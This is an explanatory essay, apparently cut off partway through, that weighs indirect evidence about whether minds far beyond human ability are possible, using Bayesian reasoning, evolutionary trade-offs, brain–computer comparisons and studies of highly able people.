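# Evidence about superhuman intelligence: what can be inferred about minds beyond the best humans

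## The question and the reasoning it requires

A superintelligence is a mind that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People have written about generally intelligent machines for as long as the field of artificial intelligence has existed. Some of them expect a superintelligence to end ageing or rearrange matter at will, while others doubt that the idea makes sense. No one has ever observed a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from evolution, differences among people, machines that beat humans at particular tasks, the limits set by physics and chance, and the mathematics of ideal inference.

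We can estimate how likely a chess engine is to beat the world champion because engines have played strong humans many times, and chess ratings convert such results into a probability for the next game. We have no comparable record for estimating how likely a mind that surpasses every human at everything is to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease within a year, because we have not observed such a mind. Forecasters can use other cases, such as past technologies or the arrival of humans among the apes, but people disagree about which of them resemble this one.

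A person can still hold a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) about the second question, but it is hard to say what should change it and by how much.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about superintelligence tend to conflate three questions: whether superhuman minds are possible, how far above humans they could be, and what they would achieve in the world with the extra ability.

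A performance on a task is superhuman if it beats the human maximum, which is the best performance any human has reached without help from a machine that could do the task itself. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes what is physically possible from what anyone could build. For example, a waterfall whose water moves exactly as Niagara's did over the last ten minutes is physically possible, because it has just happened, but people may never be able to recreate it on purpose. Nobody could specify the water's movements in a usable form, and the smallest error in the starting state would soon produce a different waterfall. AI Impacts thinks that neither obstacle applies to building a mind, and therefore that physical possibility strongly suggests feasibility. This judgement covers only the two obstacles the group could think of, and there may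 be others.

How far a mind could surpass humans at a task depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Headroom varies enormously between tasks. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no mind could play it better, though one might play it faster or with fewer resources. A person choosing lunch from a menu already gets most of the possible value. AI Impacts argues that Go and many other tasks have more headroom, but says it has seen no careful accounting of how many do.

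The outside world also limits what a mind can do. A mind that designs a drug in an afternoon still has to wait while patients take it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take seriously the prospect that machines will far surpass people, but they warn that such a system would not be omnipotent. They write that nobody can say with certainty that it could cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the planet's climate.

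People confuse these questions in both directions. Some conclude that superintelligence will cure ageing because brains exist and physics allows better ones, but that doesn't follow without knowing how much headroom there is above humans. Nor does the impossibility of omnipotence make superintelligence a myth, since a mind can fall far short of omnipotence and still outperform everyone alive. Any mind far above humans is also above humans, so probability theory requires that credence in the first never exceed credence in the second.

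### A definition that depends on people

How probable superintelligence seems depends on how strict the definition is. AI Impacts uses a loose one, a set of AI systems that together match people on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them on some. Genewein and colleagues use a much stricter one. They define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify as ASI because each excels at only one task.

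To make the bar for ASI concrete, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. The group is about the size of a specialised research field or a big corporation. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies of one system working in parallel, so the comparison may be between two large groups.

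Genewein and colleagues fix the date at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools, textbooks and schooling improve, so a standard defined relative to humans rises over time. A mathematician with a computer can do things that the same mathematician with a pencil cannot. In the extreme case, the definition fails because humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues prevent this by fixing the year and by choosing a group too small, with too little time, to build an ASI. The human maximum prevents it by ruling out help from a machine that could do the task itself. But the human maximum still rises whenever somebody sets a new record, so a claim that a system is superhuman holds only as of a given date.

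Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition with no fixed date, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to what it can do. They prefer the 2010 version because the alternative sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. The alternative could also be misread to mean that humans would have no role left, but people would still need to direct the system towards results that people want.

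Some researchers would stop measuring machine intelligence against human intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities shaped by constraints and selective pressures, and argues that there is no reason why the most capable machines should share its profile. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system acquires new skills, inside and outside the human domain. That may well be a better measure of progress, but finding out whether a machine could do what no human can still requires comparing it with people.

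### How evidence should change a credence

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that says how to revise a credence when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 20% in a hypothesis is the same as odds of 1 to 4: one part for, four parts against. The credence before the evidence is the prior, the credence after it is the posterior, and the rule reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

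The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Packing odd-shaped parcels into a lorry is a task with a clear score, the share of the space filled. Suppose the best human packers have never filled more than 80%, and there are only two hypotheses: either headroom is wide and some arrangement fills 95%, or headroom is narrow and no arrangement fills more than 82%. An observer thinks the narrow hypothesis is four times as probable as the wide one, so the prior odds on wide headroom are 1 to 4. The packers then get a whole day for each lorry instead of the usual hour, and they beat their record by one percentage point. The observer gives this result a 60% chance if headroom is wide, since many better arrangements would exist, and a 15% chance if it is narrow. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives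 even odds, so the observer's credence in wide headroom rises from 20% to 50%.

The arithmetic is trivial, but settling on the 60 and the 15 is hard. Two people who watch the same trial and accept the same rule will reach different conclusions if they disagree about those two numbers, and most disputes about superintelligence arise in this way.

If the packers had failed instead, the observer's credence in wide headroom would have fallen to about 10.5%, because failure had a 40% chance under wide headroom and an 85% chance under narrow, a ratio of about 0.47. Before the trial, the chance of success was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 24%. The observer therefore had a 24% chance of ending at 50% and a 76% chance of ending at about 10.5%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 20%, which was the observer's starting credence.

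That is no accident of the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, calls the general law conservation of expected evidence, in an essay of the same name, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The proof takes two lines. A hypothesis H is true either together with the evidence E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E),

where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The left side is the prior and the right side is the expected posterior. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out, statisticians know the same result as the law of total expectation. It governs the size of a revision as well as its direction: the observer stood to gain 30 points from an unlikely success and to lose about 9.5 from a likely failure.

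Yudkowsky's illustration comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. If the accused had led a bad life, that proved her guilt. If she had led a good one, that also proved it, since witches take care to seem virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted as evidence against her. The judges' reasoning was mathematically inconsistent, because if a good life raises the probability of guilt, a bad life has to lower it. The same rule applies to arguments about machines. Someone who counts a machine's success at a hard task as evidence of large headroom has to accept that a long run of failures would have been evidence against it. Someone who expected machines to fail and then dismisses a success as irrelevant makes the same mistake.

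Evidence that both hypotheses predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If the observer learns that the packers find their work difficult, the odds stay at 1 to 4, because packing would feel difficult whether or not better arrangements exist. Similarly, nobody has met a superintelligence, but that would be true both if no such mind can exist and if only engineers could make one and have not yet done so. The fact therefore barely helps to distinguish those two hypotheses. It does count against a third hypothesis, that evolution readily produces such minds, because we might have expected to meet one by now.

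### The charge that there is no evidence

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote the best-known popular version of the sceptical position, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", which first appeared in the online technology magazine Backchannel in 2017. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the Long Now Foundation, which Kelly co-founded, summarises his argument that the supposedly inevitable rise of superhuman AI is a myth based on misperceptions that no evidence supports. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, where he set out the five assumptions Kelly disputes and Kelly's five counter-claims, which bear on different questions.

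| Assumption Kelly disputes | Kelly's counter-claim | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | Whether the comparison makes sense |
| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either | Possibility |
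| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the copying of human thinking in other media | Feasibility |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite | How far above humans |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | What it would achieve |

Felten answers that Kelly could be right on all five points and superintelligence could still exist, since it only has to outperform people and need not resemble human thought or grow without limit. This is a fair reply on whether superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't rebut Kelly's last two points, which matter most for the question of what such a mind could accomplish.

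Felten spends longest on the first counter-claim. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is plainly better at it than Felten because each of them beats him at every skill. In general, one mind can outrank another without a single scale if it is ahead on every dimension. If each is ahead on some dimensions, this comparison can't rank them. Felten expects that to be the situation for a long time, with machines passing people on one dimension after another. A reader commenting on the post identified a weakness in the analogy. Everyone knows which skills make up centre fielding and can measure them, but it is far from clear that anyone can do the same for intelligence.

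Kelly has continued to press that point. "We have no idea what intelligence is," he says in Every's *Transcript* of a podcast interview, and he compares our present knowledge to Isaac Newton's mistaken ideas about electricity. He suspects that intelligence is a compound, like salt, and that nobody has yet identified its elements, though he grants that a single universal intelligence is possible. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024 and published on his blog, The Technium, he denies that intelligence is a ladder and places human minds in a tiny spot at the edge of a vast space of possible minds. He also accepts that AIs can go beyond humans, as whales do in their own way. So he rejects the idea of a single ladder with people on one rung and a superintelligence many rungs up, but his view is compatible with machines that do what no person can do.

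The same memo says that artificial intelligence has not increased exponentially, only the data and computing power that go into it, and that no metric exists for intelligence beyond the human. These two claims are in tension. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper on the habit of ranking minds along one line, observes that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it has a linear ordering that can be plotted on the vertical axis. By the same reasoning, nobody can say without a metric that it has grown slowly. Performance on particular tests can be measured, however, and Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found accelerating scores across many benchmarks in recent years. They take this to suggest that capabilities have recently grown faster than linearly.

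A common reply to Kelly is that ignorance is no reason for comfort. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) treat it as a mistake to conclude from our poor understanding of intelligence that there is nothing to fear. This may be sound advice about precautions, but it gives no reason to raise our estimate of what a superintelligence could do, because our ignorance is compatible with either a high or a low limit on its abilities.

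The opposing position that engages with Kelly is that indirect evidence is still evidence. Under Bayes' rule, any observation whose likelihood ratio differs from 1 counts as evidence, even if it isn't an observation of the thing itself. AI Impacts makes such a case. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Brains also developed under limits on energy and head size that machines would not share, and the parts of a computer switch and signal far faster than neurons do. A sceptic can accept these facts but reply that they would be just as likely if machines never got far past people, which would put the likelihood ratio near 1.

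One step in the case differs from the others because it relies on an absence of evidence. AI Impacts says it knows of no reason to think human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. The strength of this argument depends on how carefully people have searched, because a careful search should have found signs by now if the human maximum were a natural limit.

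## Whether the human maximum is a natural limit

If minds could not improve much beyond the human maximum, there would have to be a cause. In a 2009 answer on the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a fixed constant. He says that people can enhance brains and that machines could in principle process information at least as efficiently as nervous systems do. Humans may seem close to a limit only because we usually compare ourselves with other animals. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that we do very well in that comparison, but it also considers a scale from zero to what is physically possible, and nobody knows where humans would fall on that scale.

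### The first species able to start a civilisation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says we fill that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it.

The argument for this depends on brains evolving over hundreds of thousands of years, while culture can change completely in a few thousand. People went from the first farms to space flight in about 12,000 years. Once a species becomes just clever enough to accumulate technology, civilisation follows before evolution can make the species much cleverer. On this argument, the human maximum is weak evidence of a limit on intelligence, just as the Wright brothers' longest flight on their first day of powered flying, 59 seconds, was weak evidence of a limit on how long aeroplanes could fly.

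Suppose, for illustration, that evolution raises a species' average ability by one unit every 300,000 years, and that 12,000 years pass between the species crossing the threshold for civilisation and its members asking how far minds can go. In that time, evolution adds only 0.04 units. The ceiling on intelligence might be one unit above the threshold or a hundred units above it. Under either hypothesis, the people asking the question are almost certain to be just over the threshold. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so observing that they are just over it barely changes the odds between the two hypotheses.

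Our position in the range above the threshold should not be treated as a random draw, because civilisation arrives early in the climb through that range. The chance of finding humans in the lowest unit should therefore be close to 1 whether the range is one unit deep or a hundred, and even odds on a low ceiling stay at about 50%. If our position were a random draw, the chance would be 1 for a range one unit deep but only 1 in 100 for a range a hundred units deep. That ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of the low ceiling would turn even odds into 99%.

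But it doesn't go below 50%. Bostrom's argument removes a reason to think the limit on intelligence is near the human level. People who conclude from the argument that most possible intelligence is far above ours have already assumed that the limit is high.

The word "stupidest" may also be too strong. Anatomically modern humans lived for roughly 200,000 years or more before anyone farmed, which on the invented numbers is enough time for evolution to add two thirds of a unit. Starting a civilisation also takes hands, language and cooperation. If our ancestors' intelligence rose well past the necessary level while they lacked something else, humans could be anywhere between the threshold and the ceiling. The threshold also applies to the species as a whole, and its most able members, who set the human maximum, may be much closer to any ceiling than the average person is.

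### Brains and computers

Comparing what brains and computers are made of gives a better reason to doubt that the limit is near. The speed figures in this table come from a summary of Bostrom's comparison that AI Impacts quotes, and several of the other rows draw on Genewein and colleagues' list of digital advantages.

| Property | Brain | Computer | What the difference offers |
|---|---|---|---|
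| Switching speed | A few hundred times a second at most | About 2 billion times a second | Faster thinking |
| Signal speed | Some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, with light | Faster thinking |
| Size | Must fit inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse | More thinking, perhaps better |
| Energy | About 20 watts | Whatever the owner can supply | More thinking |
| Working memory | A handful of items at once | Grows with the hardware | Better thinking about problems with many parts |
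| Copying | Impossible | Exact, including memories | More thinking |
| Sharing what one has learned | Slow, through speech and writing | Fast, through recorded experience or direct updates | Better thinking |
| Editing | Slow and risky | Direct | Better thinking, if somebody knows what to change |

The ratio of switching speeds is about ten million, but a machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because a brain runs billions of neurons at once and a large language model performs billions of operations for every word it produces. Reading speed is a fairer comparison. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can take in several books in seconds. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs nearly seven hours for a book of 100,000 words, so a machine that takes one second per book reads about 24,000 times as fast. That ratio is about 400 times smaller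 than the ratio of switching speeds.

A mind that thought like a person's, only faster, would reach the same answers sooner. Since people die and many problems have deadlines, that is often enough to exceed the human maximum. But speed alone doesn't help with ideas that the same mind would never have had, however long it worked.

Copying has a similar limitation. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand at proving a theorem succeeds and that a finished proof is easy to check. A thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and five thousand have a chance above 99%. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent. And if each attempt has no chance of success, no number of copies will find the proof.

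Memory and shared learning are more likely to improve the thinking itself. AI Impacts notes that no single brain can do every task as well as the best brain for that task. The human maximum is spread across many people, each of whom spent years specialising. A commenter on *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, observes that even a person far more gifted than the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and storage to be an expert in every field at once. Copies of a machine could study the fields separately and pool what they learned. A mind that merely equalled the best specialist in each field could then notice connections that no specialist could see. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a recording of someone else's decisions can teach less than making one's own, so some learning may not transfer between copies.

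More memory could even make a mind worse. The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because their expressions kept changing. He retained so much detail that he had trouble seeing what stayed the same. Genewein and colleagues report a related worry from Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and send out so little information. A machine without that limit might never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of our abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

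On balance they judge it unlikely that artificial intelligence would level off near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". Most rows of the table describe ways machines could think more or faster, and it is easy to see how a large, fast, well-coordinated group of them could outperform people. Fewer rows and weaker evidence support the claim that a single machine would have better ideas than any person with the same amount of thinking.

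### Evolutionary trade-offs

The opposing case is that evolution has been shaping brains for a very long time, so if a change would make people cleverer, we would expect it to have happened already. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and take it seriously as a warning against tampering with brains we barely understand.

Biologists usually answer this question by pointing to trade-offs. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, a 2025 review of research on animals, explains that learning faster or remembering more takes space and energy, and that one cognitive ability may conflict with another. *Beyond Comorbidity* (2026) argues that evolution has not selected a single best type of mind, because what helps in one environment hurts in another. A gene variant may also help some individuals and harm others. *Genomic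 trade-offs* (2018) gives the standard example, a variant that protects against malaria in people with one copy and causes sickle cell disease in people with two. The paper asks whether the genetic changes behind the human brain similarly gave rise to autism and schizophrenia.

Some trade-offs come from the structure of a task. Suppose a woman is picking berries from bushes that hold 100 each. Every minute she picks half of those that remain, and walking to the next bush takes three minutes. Counting the walk, she averages 12.5 berries a minute if she stays one minute at each bush, 15 if she stays two, and 13.4 if she stays four. More persistence helps her up to a point and then lowers her average. Drugs that sharpen attention sometimes show the same pattern. In a 2005 trial by Randall, Shneerson and File, the alertness drug modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower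 IQs. If evolution has put human minds at or near the peak of such a trade-off, a change in any direction will tend to make them worse.

Bostrom and Sandberg reply that the tradeoffs may have changed since our ancestors' time, that we may value things evolution does not reward, and that engineers have tools and materials that evolution lacked. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for about 60% of metabolism. This was a severe burden when food was scarce, and a large head made giving birth more dangerous for the mother. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced both problems. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), an updated version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe add that evolution has done little to select specifically for literacy or numeracy. So there is no reason to suppose that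 it has brought people near a peak in mathematics, one of the tasks where a superhuman mind would matter most.

They wrote about improving people, but the replies apply more strongly to machines. A computer does not have to find food, fit through a birth canal, or give up a sense such as smell to reason better. These biological constraints also help to explain why evolution stopped where it did. If hunger and childbirth can explain the size of our brains without a ceiling on intelligence, then the point where evolution stopped is poor evidence that such a ceiling exists.

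Trade-offs that come from the task itself apply to any mind, so a machine also has to decide when to leave a bush. But the peak from adjusting one setting, such as length of stay, does not limit overall performance. A picker who works twice as fast, taking three quarters of the remaining berries each minute, averages almost 19 a minute even if she stays at each bush for only one minute. Her best length of stay differs from the slower picker's, and her peak is higher. A machine can also run several copies with different settings, one persistent and one easily distracted, whereas a person has to compromise between the two.

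*SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that even biological intelligence could exceed the current human maximum. Genetic technologies, such as selecting embryos over many generations in the laboratory or removing the harmful mutations that everybody carries, might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. This is a projection that nobody has tried. Bostrom and Sandberg also caution that evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers cannot do with the best available technology.

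### The claim that humans are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason for thinking that no mind could be far beyond ours. In his view, people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. The analogy is with general-purpose computers, since an old laptop with enough time and memory can run any program that a supercomputer can. If explanation works the same way, a mind either has this universal ability or lacks it, people have it, and other minds can surpass us only in speed and memory.

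Deutsch's theory suggests, oddly, that even the dumbest person you know could make new advances in quantum physics, given enough time and interest. DYEL's *Ted Chiang's Understand*, the notes to a podcast episode about a short story, asks whether that person really could. One can defend the theory by saying that most people never try. But it is hard to say where the line falls between universal minds and others, and a chimpanzee's brain is built from much the same parts as ours.

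The analogy with computers also has a gap. With enough paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, including a superintelligence's, without understanding what it was doing. The mathematics of computation shows only that people can follow any set of steps, while Deutsch's argument requires that they can also understand or discover any explanation. Experience can't settle the matter either. People have never recognised an idea as beyond all human understanding, but they wouldn't expect to even if such ideas existed, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

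Even if Deutsch is right that machines could surpass people only in speed and memory, those differences could be very large. A person doing one operation a second with a pencil would need about 32 million years to repeat what a machine doing a quadrillion operations a second does in one second. Paper can't make up the difference in memory either. It can store a million research papers, but two results can't combine into a new idea until somebody has both in mind. A million papers make about 500 billion pairs, and a reader who compared one pair every second would need nearly 16,000 years. A machine could conceivably outperform tens of thousands of experts, as Genewein and colleagues require of a superintelligence, even if people could follow all of its thoughts.

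If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand whatever a superintelligence discovered, provided it explained itself and they had enough time. That would greatly help anyone who wants to check its work, but it puts no useful limit on what such a mind could do.

### What the absence of superhuman minds shows

No one has observed a superintelligence. How strongly this counts against the possibility of one depends on the probability, d, that we would have seen one by now if such minds are possible. The probability of having seen none is 1 − d if they are possible and 1 if they are impossible, so the likelihood ratio for "possible" against "impossible" is 1 − d. Someone who starts out 50% confident that superintelligence is possible ends up at 49% if d is 5%, 33% if d is 50%, and about 5% if d is 95%.

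For a cleverer species on Earth, d is small because of the same difference in speed that supports Bostrom's argument. The first species to start a civilisation takes over the planet within thousands of years, far too soon for a rival to evolve. The first civilisation on any planet will therefore usually find that its own species is the cleverest there, and this would also be true of a cleverer species if one had arisen on Earth before us. For machines, d was practically zero before computers existed. It rises as people put more skill and money into trying to build a cleverer machine, so a long run of well-funded failures would be stronger evidence of a limit than all the centuries in which nobody could try.

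The sky is a harder case because other civilisations could have started millions of years before us, and astronomers have found no accepted sign of any. If superintelligence is possible, we might put the chance that an older civilisation arose within range of our telescopes at 50%, that it built a superintelligence at 80%, that the results would be visible from a great distance at 50%, and that astronomers would have noticed them at 50%. Multiplying these gives a d of 10%, so the lack of any accepted sign lowers a credence of 50% to about 47%.

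Even that overstates the effect. An old civilisation with no superintelligence could also have sent out radio signals or built huge structures around its star, so silence is not certain even if superintelligence is impossible. If we had a 6% chance of seeing such a civilisation, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.90/0.94, and the credence falls only to 49%. A selection effect also weakens the evidence. If a superintelligence had spread through our part of the galaxy long ago and taken over the Earth, there might be no people here to notice it, so the people who do exist would see a quiet sky whether or not superintelligence is possible.

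The most uncertain of these numbers is the chance that other civilisations arose at all. Our own existence is weak evidence about it, because observers will always find that intelligent life evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens (Shulman and Bostrom 2012, *How hard is artificial intelligence?*). Other animals may be more informative. In a set of slides, Shulman considers octopuses, crows and elephants, whose last common ancestor resembled a flatworm, and infers that their level of intelligence is relatively easy to evolve from such an ancestor. If human intelligence is easy to evolve from there, the galaxy should have produced many civilisations, and its silence is harder to reconcile with a superintelligence that any of them could build and that others could see. But Shulman also allows that the last step, from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human, may be very hard, or that the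 flatworm-like ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. In either case, there may be no other civilisation within range, and we should expect a silent sky even if superintelligence is possible.

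## Extrapolating from differences among people, species and groups

Even if nothing stops minds at the human maximum, we still need a way to estimate what a better mind would achieve. One way is to extend a trend. Cleverer people tend to achieve more, so a mind cleverer than anyone might achieve more still. But this kind of estimate can become less reliable the further it goes beyond the data. Parents who know their daughter's height at 8, 9 and 10 can probably predict her height at 11 fairly well. If she grows six centimetres a year and they extend that trend to age 50, they will predict a height of nearly four metres.

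The extrapolation therefore requires that the trend holds up to the top of the human range and that we have some reason to think it continues further. Researchers can test the first requirement by studying the most able people. If extra ability stops helping at some level within this group, we should expect less from a mind more able than any of them.

### Differences within the top 1%

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. Children in the study took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by age 13. Very able children all score near the maximum on tests meant for their age, but an exam for 17-year-olds spreads out their scores.

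In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years. They compared people whose highest degree was at the same level, in case high scores helped only by getting people into doctoral programmes. In these comparisons, people with higher maths scores in childhood were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) reviewed this evidence in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* and rejected the idea that differences in ability stop mattering above some threshold.

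The pattern continues at higher scores. Among about 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000, 44% held a doctorate, medical degree or law degree by age 38 (Vanderbilt University, 2014). The figure was about 2% for the population and about a quarter for participants in the study's earlier groups from the top 1%. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) found similar results among 259 equally gifted children whom a separate Duke University programme had identified. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

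Some of these children's later success may also be due to the opportunities that a high score brought them. A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* passes on the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of the participants in the study of the very top scorers had skipped grades or accelerated their schooling in some other way. Comparing people with similar degrees removes part of this problem, but two people with doctorates may still have had very different teachers.

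Other research gives little support to a threshold. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* lists almost as many different thresholds as there are studies, which would be odd if a real one existed. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, find little consistent evidence for a threshold and note that several studies reporting one had small samples.

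But they also cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between cognitive ability and achievement in science was only 0.19. If the relation is a straight line, a person three standard deviations above average in ability will on average be 0.57 standard deviations above average in achievement. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) For a mind ten standard deviations above average in ability, which is further out than anyone alive, the same line predicts achievement 1.9 standard deviations above average, a level that about 3% of people exceed.

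This forecast is implausible for a mind that can outthink everyone. The correlation is low because people of equal ability differ in their interests, luck and opportunities. It measures how closely achievement tracks ability among people, and is weak evidence about what a large increase in ability could do. The meta-analysis also excluded gifted people and relied mainly on one questionnaire of self-reported achievements.

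### Ability among top earners

Swedish data seem to point the other way. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched the scores of 59,000 men on a compulsory military test with their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

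Luck could produce this result. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which an early success makes the next one more likely. Moderately skilled people far outnumber extremely skilled ones, so when luck compounds this way, most people at the very top are moderately skilled and very lucky.

But the plateau doesn't appear in neighbouring countries. Terviö's preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), used similar military tests from Finland and found that average ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings distribution. Terviö's later paper with Bratsberg and Rogeberg, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), covers more than 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway. In both countries, the top 1% of earners scored about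 one standard deviation above the median earner, and the relation was steepest at the top. Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. One possible cause is the line between wages and income from capital, which matters most for the rich. Until someone finds the cause, the Finnish and Norwegian results should count for more than the Swedish one, because they come from two countries and each covers about six times as many men.

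Even a real plateau would not show that ability stops helping. Keuschnigg and colleagues compare the average ability of people at different levels of earnings, whereas the extrapolation depends on how much people at different levels of ability achieve. Suppose that 1,000 brilliant and 99,000 ordinary people start work. A fifth of the brilliant people and a twentieth of the ordinary people become well paid, and luck alone then makes a tenth of the well paid very rich. Brilliant people make up 3.9% of the well paid (200 of 5,150) and 3.9% of the very rich (20 of 515), so average ability is the same in both groups. Yet a brilliant person is four times as likely as an ordinary one to become very rich.

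We also can't learn much about exceptional ability from the military tests. The Swedish study used a nine-grade scale, and on the standard definition the top grade covers about the top 4% of people. Everyone in the precocious youth study would fall into that grade, so the two studies barely overlap.

Income is a poor measure of what we want to know. Pay in the Swedish financial sector rose enormously over several decades, but Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* finds no evidence that workers there became more talented. Pay also depends heavily on rank. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, a blog about rationality, imagines a virus that kills so many clever people that the distribution of intelligence shifts down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, because somebody would fill the jobs. They would probably also be among the cleverest people alive, even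 if they discovered much less.

Inventions are more relevant evidence. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Forecasting is better still because every prediction can be scored. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a preprint on the limits of machine ability, describes a tournament in which the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. Being able to predict about three times as far ahead is a large but limited advantage, and practice may explain part of it.

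### The claim that very high IQ adds little

In a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet used evidence about human IQ to argue against superintelligence. He accepts that a person with an IQ of 130 will usually do better in life than one with an IQ of 70, but sees no evidence that an IQ of 170 leads to more impact than one of 130. He notes that many important scientists had scores in the 120s or 130s, as did many mediocre ones. Richard Feynman reported a score of 126. Chollet concludes that circumstances limit people at that level and that more intelligence would not help.

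The examples are weaker than they look because so few people have an IQ of 170. On the usual scale, people above 130 outnumber people above 170 by about 15,000 to 1. If each person above 170 were 100 times as likely as the others to make a great discovery, they would still make fewer than one in a hundred of the discoveries, and a list of famous scientists would look much as Chollet describes. The precocious youth study is a better test. Its results count against his view at least up to the top 1 in 10,000, or an IQ of about 156, but nobody has followed a large sample at 170.

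His point about circumstances still holds. The Overcoming Bias discussion gives the example of two identical Einsteins, one locked in an asylum and the other free to do physics and write letters, of whom only the second will change physics. But if achievement depends on ability multiplied by opportunity, more ability helps everyone who has any opportunity. How much a superintelligence could achieve would then depend partly on which laboratories, money and people it had access to, and we can't learn that from studies of human ability.

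### The human maximum and the number of people

The best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one, so the human maximum depends partly on how many humans there are. The table gives the expected score of the best person if ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Number of people | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | As an IQ |
|---|---|---|
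| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 173 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 196 |
| 16 billion | 6.5 | 198 |
| 8 trillion | 7.4 | 211 |

The expected best rises slowly as the population grows because the bell curve thins out so fast. Around 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, the number of people beyond a given point halves with every further 0.1 standard deviations. Doubling the population therefore raises the expected best by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and multiplying it by a thousand raises it by about 1.

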